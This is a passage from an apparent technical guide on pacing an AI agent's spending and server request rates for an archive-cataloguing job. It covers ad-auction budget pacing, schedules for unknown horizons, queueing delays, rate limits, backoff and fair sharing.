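If a campaign has to spend $10 every hour and few people are online at three in the morning, the software can reach that target only by paying more for each ad placement or accepting worse placements. Platforms therefore divide the budget according to expected traffic and value. Yahoo's system, for example, uses past data to build a daily spending curve for each campaign and adjusts bids to stay on it.

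Suppose that 40% of the valuable traffic in the example comes between six and ten in the evening. The target is then $24 an hour for those four hours and $7.20 an hour for the other 20. An advertiser who spends $16 between seven and eight is now $8 below target, although the same spending was $6 above target under the flat plan. The shadow price therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.34, and the bid on a $1 ad rises from 67 to 75 cents.

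Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* that one past observation for each time slot can be enough to draw such a curve. For example, data from one week supplies a target for every hour of the next. The software calculates the shadow price that would have used up the budget in the first week, then sets each slot's target to the amount it would have spent in that slot at that price.

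Reusing last week's shadow price directly can fail badly. In an example from the same paper, an advertiser can afford half of the coming opportunities, each of which costs 1. In the past data, just over half were worth slightly more than 1 and the rest slightly less, so the calculated shadow price is slightly above 1. This week all of them are worth slightly less than 1. An advertiser who keeps the old shadow price buys nothing, even though the values have barely changed. One who keeps the old spending targets instead notices the underspending, lowers the shadow price and starts buying.

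The archive's agent could take its targets from last month's accession log and catalogue requests. If boxes arrive mostly on Tuesdays, it should expect to use more of its budget on Tuesdays without treating that as an error. But it can work on the backlog at any time, because the old pages don't arrive on a schedule.

### What the guarantees assume

Researchers judge these rules by regret, the gap between what a rule achieves and what was possible with full knowledge of every auction. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Balseiro and Gur showed in 2019 that the shadow-price rule's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. With 100 times as many auctions, total regret grows at most about tenfold, so regret per auction falls to about a tenth or less.

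Balseiro and Gur assumed that every auction is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. They also assumed that an advertiser's value for an ad is unrelated to rivals' bids, which is rarely true because advertisers often want to reach the same people, and that the bound meets technical conditions on smoothness and curvature. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni obtained the same rate without the last two assumptions. They still require limits on how much of the budget any one request can use and how much it can return, an option to decline every request, a known number of periods, and a budget that grows in proportion to that number. No method can guarantee a better rate in general, even if it knows the distribution.

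The guarantee is much weaker if the auctions can come in any order. The rule then achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best result in hindsight, and the fraction depends on how large a single purchase can be. If one ad can cost five times the average budget per auction, the fraction is a fifth, and no method can guarantee more without further assumptions. The advertiser can't know whether to buy now or wait for a better opportunity that may not come.

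Daily and weekly cycles fall between these cases. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni show that a flat target works reasonably well when the period contains many similar cycles, because busy and quiet hours average out. An hourly plan therefore matters most for short budgets, since a one-day budget covers only one daily cycle while a monthly budget covers 30.

Another of their results holds for every sequence of requests. If the step is small enough and of the usual size, the budget doesn't run out long before the end, and the number of periods left when it does grows only with the square root of the total. This is because overspending raises the shadow price until further overspending stops, as in the $240 example. Frequent updates therefore help an agent. Updating once a day gives only 30 corrections in a month, so the budget could run out more than five days early (the square root of 30), and a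 constant in the bound could make that longer. An agent that updates after every few pages gets a much tighter bound.

The bidding formula depends on the second-price auction. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so a bid affects the price as well as the outcome. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and that the best bid in these auctions can be a complicated function of value. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) observes that much research on them still uses a simple multiplier even though it isn't optimal. The archive's agent doesn't have this problem because its price is fixed.

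### When every bidder paces

So far, this section has taken rivals' bids as given, but on a real platform the rivals are pacing too. If one advertiser lowers its bids, a rival may win more ads and then have to bid less. Or the rival may pay less for the ads it was already winning, and can then bid more. Since the effect can go either way, it isn't obvious that the adjustments ever settle.

Conitzer and colleagues define a pacing equilibrium as a set of multipliers, one for each bidder, at which everyone either spends their full budget or bids their full value. In the notation above, the multiplier is 1 / (1 + m). They prove that such an equilibrium always exists, but bidders may not find it by reacting to each other. In one of their examples, three bidders take turns choosing the best response to the others, and after five rounds all three have returned to their starting multipliers.

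There can also be several equilibria with very different results. In another example, two bidders with $1 each compete for the same item, and either could be the one who bids low. A third bidder pays $100 for a separate item that the first also wants if the first bids at full value, but only $1 if the first bids low. Total revenue is $102 in one equilibrium and $3 in the other, with the same budgets and preferences. Such gaps are possible but probably uncommon, since Conitzer and colleagues found that multiple equilibria were very rare in the random markets they simulated.

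*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that when all bidders adjust their bids with a rule like the one above, total liquid welfare is on average at least half of the best achievable, even if the bids never converge. Liquid welfare is the value each advertiser receives, counted only up to that advertiser's budget. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions. Half is a low guarantee, and because it applies only to the total, an individual bidder could do much worse.

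### What platforms do by default

Google used to let advertisers choose "accelerated" delivery, which spent the budget faster than the standard method. Sobti (2019), a product manager at Google, announced in *Search and Shopping campaigns will now be using improved Standard delivery* that this option would end on September 17 of that year for search campaigns, shopping campaigns and budgets shared between campaigns. Sobti explained that accelerated delivery could raise the cost of a click by increasing competition early in the day, or spend most of the money in earlier time zones. It also wasn't effective for campaigns that never reached their budget. Sobti (2020), in *All Google Ads campaigns will now be using improved Standard delivery*, extended the change to display, video, app and hotel campaigns that spring.

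Google, however, lets most campaigns spend up to twice their average daily budget on any one day, and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month, according to *About spending limits*. With a budget of $10 a day, an advertiser may pay $20 on a busy day but no more than $304 in the month. If $23 worth of clicks come in that day before the software stops the ads, Google covers the extra $3.

In 2026, Google changed how it interprets the daily budget of a campaign that doesn't run every day. If an advertiser set $100 a day and switched the campaign off on some days, leaving 20 active days in the month, Google used to aim to spend $2,000. It now aims to spend $3,040, the full monthly limit, by spending more on the active days. Google's help page gives June 1, 2026 as the starting date, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026) reproduces an earlier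 email to advertisers that announced a gradual start on March 1. Some advertisers may have switched off ten days because they wanted to spend a third less, and Google now expects them to lower the daily budget to do that.

These defaults are decent evidence that people who set a daily budget seldom want all of it spent early in the day, but weaker evidence that they want all of it spent by the end of the month, because the platform earns money from that spending. *Pacing with ROI*, a study of sponsored search on eBay, for example, includes the platform's minimum spending requirements among the constraints its algorithms must meet.

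Ad campaigns can overspend near the end of a period, as DoorDash's did. The company charges for an ad when a customer places an order, which may be some time after the click. It used to pace spending for most of the day and then remove all limits in the last few hours to use up what remained, a common practice known as fast finish. Orders from earlier clicks kept arriving after a campaign had reached its spending goal, and large companies' campaigns overspent by nearly 25% in the first week of June 2024. Small daily excesses could also use up a monthly budget early, leaving an advertiser with no ads for several days at the end of the month.

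Garg and colleagues' new system starts the final push later for campaigns that have overspent before, and removes the limits gradually over an hour. With the paper's illustrative settings, an all-day campaign with a record of 25% overspending would start its final push at about 10 p.m. instead of 8:24 p.m. In a one-week test, DoorDash split each campaign's budget between the old system and the new one. Average overspending fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, and ads ran 45 minutes longer each day. Garg and colleagues caution that statistical significance is hard to reach with a sample of advertisers rather than users. Still, the result suggests that when charges arrive late, an agent should subtract the expected charges for unfinished jobs before deciding how much it has left.

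### Where the analogy ends

The target r is the budget divided by the number of periods, so using the method requires knowing when the money should run out. An ad platform has that date. If the archive's agent assumes a month and the director meant a quarter, the rule will steer spending towards a rate three times too high. Frequent corrections don't help, because each one moves spending towards the same wrong target. Choosing a pace without a known end date is a separate problem.

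Advertisers also usually want to spend their budgets, so the platforms' methods speed up spending when it falls behind. This makes sense for a restaurant that would get fewer customers if it left part of its daily budget unspent. In the archive, the agent would end up cataloguing pages nobody wants on the last day of the month, using credit that the staff could have spent the next month. The agent can use the part of the method that slows it down when it is ahead of its target, without treating underspending as an error.

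Another difference is that an ad opportunity disappears within moments, so an advertiser has to decide on each one before seeing the next. Pages in the backlog will still be there next month, so the agent can sort them all by value and start at the top. It needs the shadow price mainly to compare those pages with new arrivals and with work that hasn't come in yet.

The most important difference is that auction prices reflect other people's demand. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the next-highest bid, which roughly indicates how much somebody else wanted the same ad. A bidder who takes ads that others want badly therefore spends the budget faster. The archive's agent pays 2 cents a page whether or not a colleague is waiting for the same capacity, and it reads scans from the file server for free. Its shadow price can show that its own money is getting scarce, but not what the readers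 and the six staff members need. Most shared servers give only indirect signs of other people's needs, such as slower responses.

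## Choosing a pace when the end date is unknown

The archive's agent may be able to infer only a range from the evidence, for example that the $3,000 has to last between 10 and 90 days. An even pace would be $300 a day over 10 days or about $33 a day over 90. The shadow-price method from ad auctions can hold spending to either pace, but it can't determine which to choose.

Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022) study this problem in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*. In their model, requests arrive one at a time, each drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The decision maker sees a request, chooses how much of a budget B, if any, to spend on it, and collects a reward. The decision maker knows that the number of requests, T, lies between t1 and t2, but learns T only when the requests stop.

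The benchmark is again the best result possible in hindsight, which now includes knowing T. A method's competitive ratio is the fraction of that result it achieves on average under the worst combination of distribution and T in the range.

### Guessing one date

The obvious approach is to pick a likely end date and spend evenly until then. To show how much value a wrong guess loses, Balseiro and colleagues take a case in which every request is the same and spending x on it yields x^r, with r between 0 and 1. Returns diminish, so with r = 1/2, for example, the agent must spend four times as much in a day to get twice the value. This describes new pages at the archive reasonably well if the agent catalogues the most useful of each day's arrivals first. Because returns diminish, the best plan in hindsight is to spread the budget B evenly over the T periods, spending B/T in each.

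Suppose the agent spreads its budget evenly over T\* days. If the period ends at t1, the agent gets (t1/T\*)^r of the best possible value, and if the period lasts until t2, it gets (T\*/t2)^(1−r). With a $3,000 budget, spending $300 a day uses up the money in 10 days, leaving nothing for the other 80 if the period lasts 90 days. Spending about $33 a day leaves $2,667 unspent if the period ends on day 10. With r = 1/2, the agent gets a third of the best possible value in either case.

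When r is close to 1, leaving money unspent is worse than running out, because returns hardly diminish and little is lost by spending early. When r is close to 0, running out is worse, because the number of days that get any money matters far more than how much each day gets. An agent that doesn't know r can't guarantee more than 1/√(t2/t1) by guessing one date. For the archive, that is a third, achieved by guessing 30 days.

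A standard trick in machine learning is to plan for a short period and, if the task continues, plan again for one twice as long. This fails when the resource is a fixed stock, because the first plan uses up the whole budget and leaves nothing for the second.

Balseiro and colleagues prove that when the range of possible end dates is wide, no method can achieve a competitive ratio above e · ln ln(t2/t1) / ln(t2/t1), which falls towards zero as the range widens. For the archive's ninefold range, a more exact version of the bound rules out any guarantee above roughly 80%. The limit applies even when all requests are identical and the decision maker knows this beforehand. In the worst case it also applies when the decision maker knows the probability of each end date, so a good estimate of those probabilities helps but doesn't restore the guarantees available with a fixed date. If T has no upper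 limit, no method can guarantee a positive competitive ratio. An agent told to "keep up to date" therefore has to settle on a latest plausible end date before it can use these results.

### A schedule that slows down

Balseiro and colleagues do offer a schedule that comes close to the theoretical limit as the range grows. Let

c = 1 / (1 + ln(t2/t1))

The agent aims to spend cB/t1 in each period up to t1, and cB/k in each later period k. For the archive, ln 9 is about 2.2, so c is about 0.31. The agent spends about $94 a day for the first ten days, then $47 on day 20, $31 on day 30 and $10 on day 90.

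This stays within the budget. The first t1 periods use cB in total, and the rest use cB × (1/(t1+1) + … + 1/t2). The sum in brackets is at most ln(t2/t1), so the total is at most cB × (1 + ln(t2/t1)), which equals B. In the archive's case the total is $2,959, leaving $41.

The guarantee follows from comparing the schedule with even spending. If the period turns out to be 30 days, the best plan would have been to spend $100 a day. The schedule allowed at least $31 on each of those days, and because returns diminish, 31% of the money buys at least 31% of the value. The same comparison works for any end date in the range. Balseiro and colleagues extend the result to random requests with a shadow price that steers spending towards each period's target. That version loses a further amount, which shrinks as the number of requests in the shortest possible period grows.

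The table shows total spending by the end date and, in brackets, the share of the best possible value when r = 1/2.

| Plan | Ends on day 10 | Ends on day 30 | Ends on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 a day | $3,000 (100%) | $3,000 (58%) | $3,000 (33%) |
| $100 a day | $1,000 (58%) | $3,000 (100%) | $3,000 (58%) |
| $33 a day | $333 (33%) | $1,000 (58%) | $3,000 (100%) |
| Slowing schedule | $938 (56%) | $1,939 (79%) | $2,959 (93%) |

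The schedule avoids the worst results of the two extreme guesses, but it isn't clearly better than $100 a day. Its guarantee across all values of r is 31%, slightly below the 33% from planning for 30 days. The simple formula guarantees more than the best single guess only when the latest date is more than about 12 times the earliest. With a hundredfold range, the formula guarantees 18%, compared with 10% for the best single guess.

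Balseiro and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that computes the best schedule of this kind for a given range. For a range of 10 to 100 periods, it raises the guarantee from 30% to 54%. So an agent with a fairly narrow range should run that algorithm or plan for a date in the middle, rather than rely on the formula.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to set how fast an LLM agent uses its budget. Here t1 is the number of decision rounds the budget would cover if each round used a lot of it, and t2 is the number if each round used little. An agent that can't predict how much of its budget each step will use therefore has an uncertain horizon even if nobody has set an end date.

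An agent that recalculates the schedule every morning can set its spending target far too high. On day 11 it has $2,062 left and knows that the period will last between 1 and 80 more days. With those numbers, the formula gives a target of $383 for that day, while the original schedule allowed $85. The agent should keep to the original schedule until it learns something new about the end date, other than that another day has passed.

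If one date is much more likely than the others, the agent can blend two plans. Balseiro and colleagues combine a scaled-down version of the slowing schedule with a scaled-down even plan that ends on the predicted date. If the archive's agent predicts 30 days and gives each plan half weight, it spends $97 a day at first and $66 on day 30, then drops to $15 on day 31. The blend guarantees at least 66% of the best result if the prediction is right, but only 16% if it is wrong. In a simulation with between 400 and 1,600 requests, a method that relied on a prediction of 400 did far worse than a blended one when 1,200 arrived.

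### Comparing the budget left with the time left

A simpler rule needs no logarithms. In Pillai (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits*, an algorithm decides which users should see an ad while it is still learning who responds. It computes

pace ratio = (share of budget left) / (share of time left)

and divides its minimum value per dollar by this ratio. A ratio below 1 means that money is running out faster than time, so the minimum rises.

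Suppose the archive's agent has spent $1,500 after ten days. If it assumes a 30-day period, it has half its budget and two thirds of its time left, so the ratio is 0.75 and the minimum rises by a third. If it assumes 90 days, the ratio is 0.56 and the minimum rises by nearly 80%. If it assumes 15 days, the ratio is 1.5 and the minimum falls by a third. The rule therefore needs an end date as much as the shadow-price method does. Pillai describes it as a heuristic, with no proof that it converges on the right threshold.

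An agent that knows only a range of possible end dates can calculate the ratio for the earliest and latest ones. If the ratio is below 1 even for the earliest date, the agent is spending too fast whichever date is correct. If it is above 1 even for the latest date, the budget gives no reason to slow down. If it is above 1 for the earliest date but below 1 for the latest, the right pace depends on the actual end date, so the agent has a reason to look for more evidence about it.

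Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, use a related measure, the budget per remaining task, to choose which language model should attempt each task. They assume that the number of tasks is known, and show that it can affect which model to choose as well as how fast to spend. In a simple case with two models, one with risky costs and one with predictable costs, the best first choice can switch from the risky model to the predictable one and back again as the number of remaining tasks grows.

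An agent can manage without a known end date if it has a limit on average cost per request instead of a fixed total budget. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) lets an operator set such a limit, for example half a cent, and favours cheaper models whenever its recent average cost rises above it. In tests with models whose prices differed by a factor of about 530, the average never exceeded the limit by more than about 4%. The software can also spend much less than the limit when a cheap model is good enough.

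Limiting the cost of each request suits a company whose income grows with its traffic. It doesn't protect a fixed budget, because twice as many requests use up the money twice as fast. A limit of 2 cents a page would let the archive's agent spend all $3,000 in one afternoon. A limit of $20 a day would prevent that, but choosing $20 means choosing to make the money last 150 days.

### Making money last and using it up

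A pace ratio above 1 lowers the minimum, so the agent starts using the resource for work it had previously turned down. Whether that helps depends on how much useful work is left.

In *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026), Di, Shi and colleagues tested this on agents that hold instructions to carry out later, such as releasing an order once an inspection has passed. The agent has to check whether the condition holds, and each check uses up part of a shared allowance. One version checked whenever a check's predicted usefulness exceeded a fixed threshold. Another adjusted the threshold according to the remaining allowance and time.

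On PM-Bench, a set of simulated weeks, pacing used more checks without improving the results at the two larger allowances. With 126 checks allowed, the fixed threshold used 91 on average and the paced version used 112, and both scored 0.811 out of 1. With 168 allowed, they used 116 and 130, and their scores were again equal. On GoodAI, a test of memory in long conversations, pacing raised accuracy from 0.946 to 0.967 with 31 checks allowed and from 0.951 to 0.971 with 41, using on average less than half a check more in each case. The fixed threshold already used nearly the whole allowance on GoodAI, so the gain probably came from the timing of the checks.

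Pacing helped more when checks were very scarce. With only ten checks allowed for a week on PM-Bench, the fixed-threshold policy used them all in less than a third of the week. Di and colleagues raised the score from about 0.62 to 0.64 by tuning the pacing rule for small allowances. Without the tuning, pacing made no difference. A policy trained on schedules worked out with hindsight for whole weeks reached about 0.65. At allowances of 31 and 42 checks, the policy trained to plan ahead was identical to one trained only on immediate value, because there were enough checks for all the useful opportunities.

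The archive could be in either position. If every page deserves an entry, $3,000 is far too little and the agent has to ration. But if readers will only ever want one page in five and the agent can identify those pages, covering them costs $800 for the backlog and $360 for 90 days of new pages. An agent that always covers only the wanted pages would spend $1,160 and never need to pace itself. A rule that can speed up spending as well as slow it, as the ad platforms' rules do, would spend the remaining $1,840 on pages nobody reads. Capping the pace ratio at 1 prevents this.

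The slowing schedule has a similar bias. It spends heavily at first so that little remains if the period ends soon, and its guarantee counts all unspent money as a loss. That is correct for credit that could expire without warning. In the archive, however, the staff can still use leftover credit. If the director calls a halt on day 10, the $2,667 left by the slower plan keeps its full value to the office, but the archive has lost time because some pages that could have been done are still waiting.

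A short warning before the end can remove the need to spend early, even where leftovers are worthless. Wang, Nourmohammadi Sigaroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop Matters*, consider a seller who has a fixed stock of a good such as energy, faces changing prices, and can sell only a limited amount in each step. If the highest price is ten times the lowest and trading may stop at any moment, the best method guarantees 30% of the profit possible in hindsight. The guarantee rises to 48% if the seller gets just enough notice to sell the remaining stock at the maximum rate. When there are many steps, knowing the end date from the start gives practically the same guarantee.

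The archive's agent works fast enough to use any leftover credit on a day's notice if the director wanted that, although the rush would affect staff and readers. It cannot recover credit it has already spent. When the agent can expect a warning, it therefore has reason to start nearer to $33 a day than to $94.

### Finite jobs, hidden deadlines and early lessons

The slowing schedule poorly suits a job with a fixed amount of work, such as cataloguing a backlog of 100,000 pages for $2,000. An agent on the schedule would finish on day 33, while one spending $300 a day would finish within a week and have the same $1,000 left. The mathematics assumes that each day's opportunities disappear when the day ends, but the pages in a backlog remain available.

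A hidden deadline is closer to the case the schedule was designed for. Suppose an exhibition opens on day 20 and the director forgot to mention it. By then the agent would have spent $1,566 and catalogued about 78,000 pages, compared with 33,000 at $33 a day. But the guarantee measures total value by adding up the value of each day's work. If the exhibition needs a complete catalogue of one 100,000-page collection, 78,000 pages may be worth very little. The order of work then matters as much as the pace. An agent that finishes one collection before opening the next, starting with the collections that readers request most, will have something usable whenever the work stops.

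The schedule fits worst when early results improve later choices. Balseiro and colleagues assume that what the agent buys today has no effect on the requests that arrive tomorrow. In Pillai's ad experiments with a budget of $5,000, raising the weight on exploration from its lowest to its highest tested value nearly doubled the number of users who saw an ad and then bought or signed up, from 22.5 to 43.9. The number rose to 51.4 when the algorithm began with a more modest assumption about how well ads work. Pillai attributes this gain to spending less early and saving money for more valuable users later.

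At the archive, the agent can't tell which entries are useful until readers search for them, which may take weeks. The slowing schedule would have it spend $938 on 47,000 pages in the first ten days, before it has much of that evidence. If it instead worked through a small sample from each collection, paused, and then worked faster on whatever readers use, its spending would rise before it fell.

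Old records can shorten the pause. Pillai also compared the learning algorithm with one trained beforehand on past data. The pretrained algorithm was unreliable with few records, but it did better than the other at 7,500 and achieved more than twice as much at 50,000. Those numbers come from ad responses and won't apply to an archive, but if the reading room has kept years of catalogue requests, the agent should study them before it pays for its first page.

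## What rate a shared system can bear

With a budget of $100 a day, the archive's agent could fetch its 5,000 scans in the first few minutes of the morning. But its requests would wait in the same queue as the readers', so a pace well within the budget may be far too fast for the file server.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second on average, and readers send 60. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random moments, each takes a random time to serve, and the server deals with them one at a time in order. The mean response time, including the wait, is then

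1 / (capacity − load)

With readers alone, the mean is 1/40 of a second, or 25 milliseconds (ms). If the agent adds 20 requests a second, the mean doubles to 50 ms. If it adds 35, the mean is 200 ms, and at 40 the queue has no stable length.

The formula takes two steps to derive. Let ρ be the load divided by the capacity, which is the share of the time the server is busy. In a steady state, the queue grows from n requests to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back, so each length is ρ times as likely as the length one shorter. The mean number of requests at the server is then ρ / (1 − ρ), or 1.5 for the readers alone. By Little's law, this number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each request spends at the server, so the mean time is 1.5 / 60 seconds, or 25 ms.

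The agent gains very little by sending requests faster. Its first 20 requests a second add a total of 1.5 seconds to the readers' waiting time every second, or 75 ms for each scan the agent fetches. The next 15 add another 9 seconds, or 600 ms for each scan. At 35 requests a second, the agent has its 5,000 scans after 143 seconds instead of 250. If it fetched one scan about every seven seconds between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., it would have all 5,000 by morning and the readers would hardly notice.

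A per-minute average can also hide a burst. If the agent spreads a thousand requests over a minute, it sends about 17 a second, and the mean response time rises to only 43 ms. If it sends them all at once, a reader who clicks just afterwards waits about ten seconds, and the queue takes 25 seconds to clear because readers keep adding to it. An agent with a per-minute limit therefore also needs a per-second limit.

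Some requests also take more work to serve than others. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reports that people's requests are often answered from a cache, a store of recently used pages, without using the main servers. Bots request obscure pages that no cache holds. The archive's agent would do the same, since nobody has opened most of the backlog for years. If each of its scans took twice as much work to serve as a reader's request, 20 scans a second would use up all the spare capacity.

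Real servers handle many requests in parallel, and their traffic is less tidy than the model assumes. The model's exact figures therefore won't apply to them, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity.

### Where a client can find an acceptable rate

Some public services publish their rate limits. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the PubMed database, has long allowed a program three requests a second, or ten with a registered key. It also asks people to run large jobs on weekends, or between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. Eastern time on weekdays. arXiv, the repository of research papers, asks programs that use its search interface to send at most one request every three seconds over a single connection. Both services are free, so an agent can't infer these limits from its budget.

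An agent should read the current access rules before its first request, because posted rules change. In late 2024, the Wikimedia Foundation's *access policy* set no fixed limit, but the foundation could block a program that endangered the service. The policy advised programs to wait for each request to finish before sending another. In March 2026, a message on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, announced that the foundation had begun to enforce limits across all its interfaces, starting with anonymous bots and browsers that aren't logged in. A notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, a site for tracking faults and changes, adds that the limits apply to all Wikimedia projects combined and that programs which identify themselves get higher ones. A language model trained on the older documents would have the rules wrong.

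The agent should also find out what a rate limit counts. One developer reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that their requests kept being refused, although they believed they were within a limit of 5,000 an hour. The developer had two keys and didn't know whether they shared the allowance. Someone replied by asking which documentation the 5,000 came from.

Even a correct limit is a maximum, not a recommended rate. The operator usually sets it assuming that few clients will come near it, and Wikimedia set its 2026 limits as high as it could to disturb as few people as possible. Under the older rule in *Wikimedia REST API*, the Wikimedia Foundation asked each client to stay below 200 requests a second overall. Forty-eight clients at that maximum would have made 9,600 requests a second, roughly the rate at which Wikimedia's sites get page views, which total about 25 billion a month.

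Many websites also have a robots.txt file, which lists the addresses that crawlers should not visit. The standard for these files has no field for request rate, so an agent can follow the file fully and still overload the site. Some sites add a "crawl-delay" line, but not every crawler honours it.

The clearest signal is a refusal. When a client exceeds a limit, a web server can answer with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and can add a Retry-After header giving the number of seconds to wait or the time to come back. But this signal arrives only after the client has exceeded the limit. Many small servers never send it, and the archive's file server probably just gets slower.

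Rising latency, meaning slower responses, is an earlier sign of strain. An agent can rearrange the queue formula to estimate spare capacity as 1 divided by the mean response time. At 25 ms, the spare capacity is 40 requests a second, and at 50 ms it is 20. The estimate is rough because network delays and large files also slow responses. A few requests sent one at a time during a quiet hour would give the agent a baseline.

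Sometimes the agent needn't send the requests. The Wikimedia Foundation asks bot operators to check whether they can download its data in bulk before considering live requests. At the archive, the file server's administrator could perhaps copy the backlog onto a disk one evening, so the agent wouldn't compete with readers for old scans.

### Keeping to a rate

Once the agent has picked a rate, it can keep to it with a token bucket, which is what services usually use to enforce limits and clients use to limit themselves. The bucket gains tokens at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each request uses one. When the bucket is empty, the software delays or refuses the request. Here the bucket holds at most ten tokens and gains two a second.

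| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Accepted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 second | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

By the tenth second, 12 more tokens would have brought the total to 15, but the bucket holds only ten. The refill rate limits the average request rate over the long run, and the bucket's size limits bursts. A client that starts with a full bucket can send at most 130 requests in the first minute. An agent that wants to avoid bursts altogether can set its own bucket's capacity to one token.

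An agent using backoff waits after a refusal before it tries again. It picks each wait at random between zero and a maximum, and doubles that maximum after each failure. If the first maximum is one second, the agent might wait 0.6 seconds, then 1.3 out of a possible 2, then 2.9 out of 4, then 5.2 out of 8. If the fourth retry succeeds, the agent has waited ten seconds in total.

Randomizing the wait before each retry matters when many clients fail together. If a server refuses 50 clients at the same moment and each waits exactly one second, all 50 come back at once. By the fourth retry, random waits would spread them over eight seconds, at about six a second. When the server sends a Retry-After time, the agent should wait at least that long, plus a short random delay.

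Backoff helps only with errors that go away with time. The ledger agent that ran up $50,000 was retrying on a corrupted value, which waiting would not have fixed. An agent therefore also needs a limit on the number of attempts.

After a successful retry, the agent still has to decide how fast to continue. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, uses a well-tested method for setting its rate, called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. In classic TCP, the sender increases the amount of data in transit by a fixed step each round trip and halves it when the network loses a packet.

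The same rule can divide the archive server's spare 40 requests a second between the agent and a colleague's script. The agent starts at 4 requests a second and the script at 32. Each raises its rate by 2 per round, and both halve their rates when the total goes over 40.

| | Agent | Script | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 32 | 28 |
| After the first cut (round 2) | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| After the second cut (round 7) | 7 | 14 | 7 |
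| After the third cut (round 12) | 8.5 | 12 | 3.5 |
| After the fourth cut (round 17) | 9.25 | 11 | 1.75 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both rates halves the gap. So the two clients move towards equal shares without needing to know the server's capacity or each other's rates.

The rule finds the limit by exceeding it, which is a serious drawback on a server that people use. By the time the archive's server was failing requests, readers would have been waiting far longer than usual. The agent could instead cut its rate when the mean response time passes, say, 35 ms. With readers sending 60 requests a second, this would hold the agent to about 11 a second. LEDBAT, a congestion control method designed for background transfers, similarly slows down when delay rises, without waiting for lost data.

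Equal sharing also depends on the other users following the same rule, and readers don't halve their clicking when the server is slow. Some give up, and an agent that watches only for congestion then speeds up and takes the capacity they freed.

### How much to take by default

An agent often has to start before it has learned anything about a server. Using idle capacity is a good default when there is plenty of it and no nightly backup is scheduled for the same hours. At three in the morning, when readers send perhaps 2 requests a second, the agent could send 50 and the mean response would take 21 ms, which is faster than readers get during the day. At ten in the morning, the 40% of capacity that is idle keeps readers' responses quick. If the agent used all of it by sending 40 requests a second, readers would be stuck in an endlessly growing queue.

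Following Wikimedia's old advice to wait for each request to finish before sending the next is a gentler way to use idle capacity. An agent that sends each request the instant the last one returns always has exactly one at the server. It uses all the spare capacity of 40 requests a second, but no reader ever waits behind more than one of its requests. In the same simple model, the readers' mean response time settles at 50 ms. Each additional program that behaves this way adds 25 ms, so a total of ten, or one agent with ten parallel workers, would bring it to 275 ms.

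The archive's agent would be much slower than that if it also waited for the language model to read each scan before fetching the next. At one request to the file server every five seconds, its 5,000 pages would take about seven hours.

The agent has to decide whom to count before it can take an equal share, which sounds fairer than taking whatever capacity is idle. Dividing the server's capacity among the agent and the six staff gives each 14 requests a second, but including 30 readers as well reduces that to fewer than 3. It is also unclear whether an agent with ten workers should count as one party or ten.

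Network engineers often use a refinement called max-min fairness, in which light users get everything they ask for and heavy users split the rest equally. If the 30 readers want 2 requests a second each and the staff are busy elsewhere, the readers get 60 and the agent gets the remaining 40, which is the same overload as before. Max-min fairness works well between programs that could all use more, but it doesn't reserve the spare capacity that people need to get quick answers.

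The third default is to use a small fraction until somebody agrees to more. At 5 requests a second, the agent would raise the readers' mean response time from 25 to 29 ms. It could fetch its 5,000 scans in 17 minutes and the entire backlog in about 11 hours. The budget limits the agent far more than this rate does, so it loses practically nothing by holding back. For the archive, the small fraction is the best starting point, and the agent could use more at night if response times stay low.

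This rule works poorly for a job that is both large and urgent, so the agent should then ask whoever runs the server for a higher rate. The *Policies* of DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering, give each new member a standard block of addresses. Anyone who wants more has to show that they are already using what they have, because the maintainers don't grant space for demand that might come later. An agent asking for a higher rate could likewise show what it has fetched so far, how response times held up, and how long the rest will take.

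### Many clients, each within its limit

Agents that each use a small fraction of a system's capacity can together overload it. If the file server allowed each client 8 requests a second, one agent at that limit would raise the mean response time to 31 ms, and four would raise it to 125 ms. A fifth would bring the load to 100 requests a second, and the queue would grow without end even though all five had obeyed the limit. An agent can detect this from slower responses but not from its own request count.

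Something like this happened to the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers, librarians and developers use to query Wikimedia's free database of facts. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) records that aggressive scrapers, programs that copy data in bulk, began hitting the service on May 7, 2026. Queries timed out for many users. The overloaded service then began to throttle its own updating software, returning 429 errors, so its copy of the data fell behind. That delay triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to wikidata.org itself, so scrapers that were only reading data from the query service also disrupted people using the main site.

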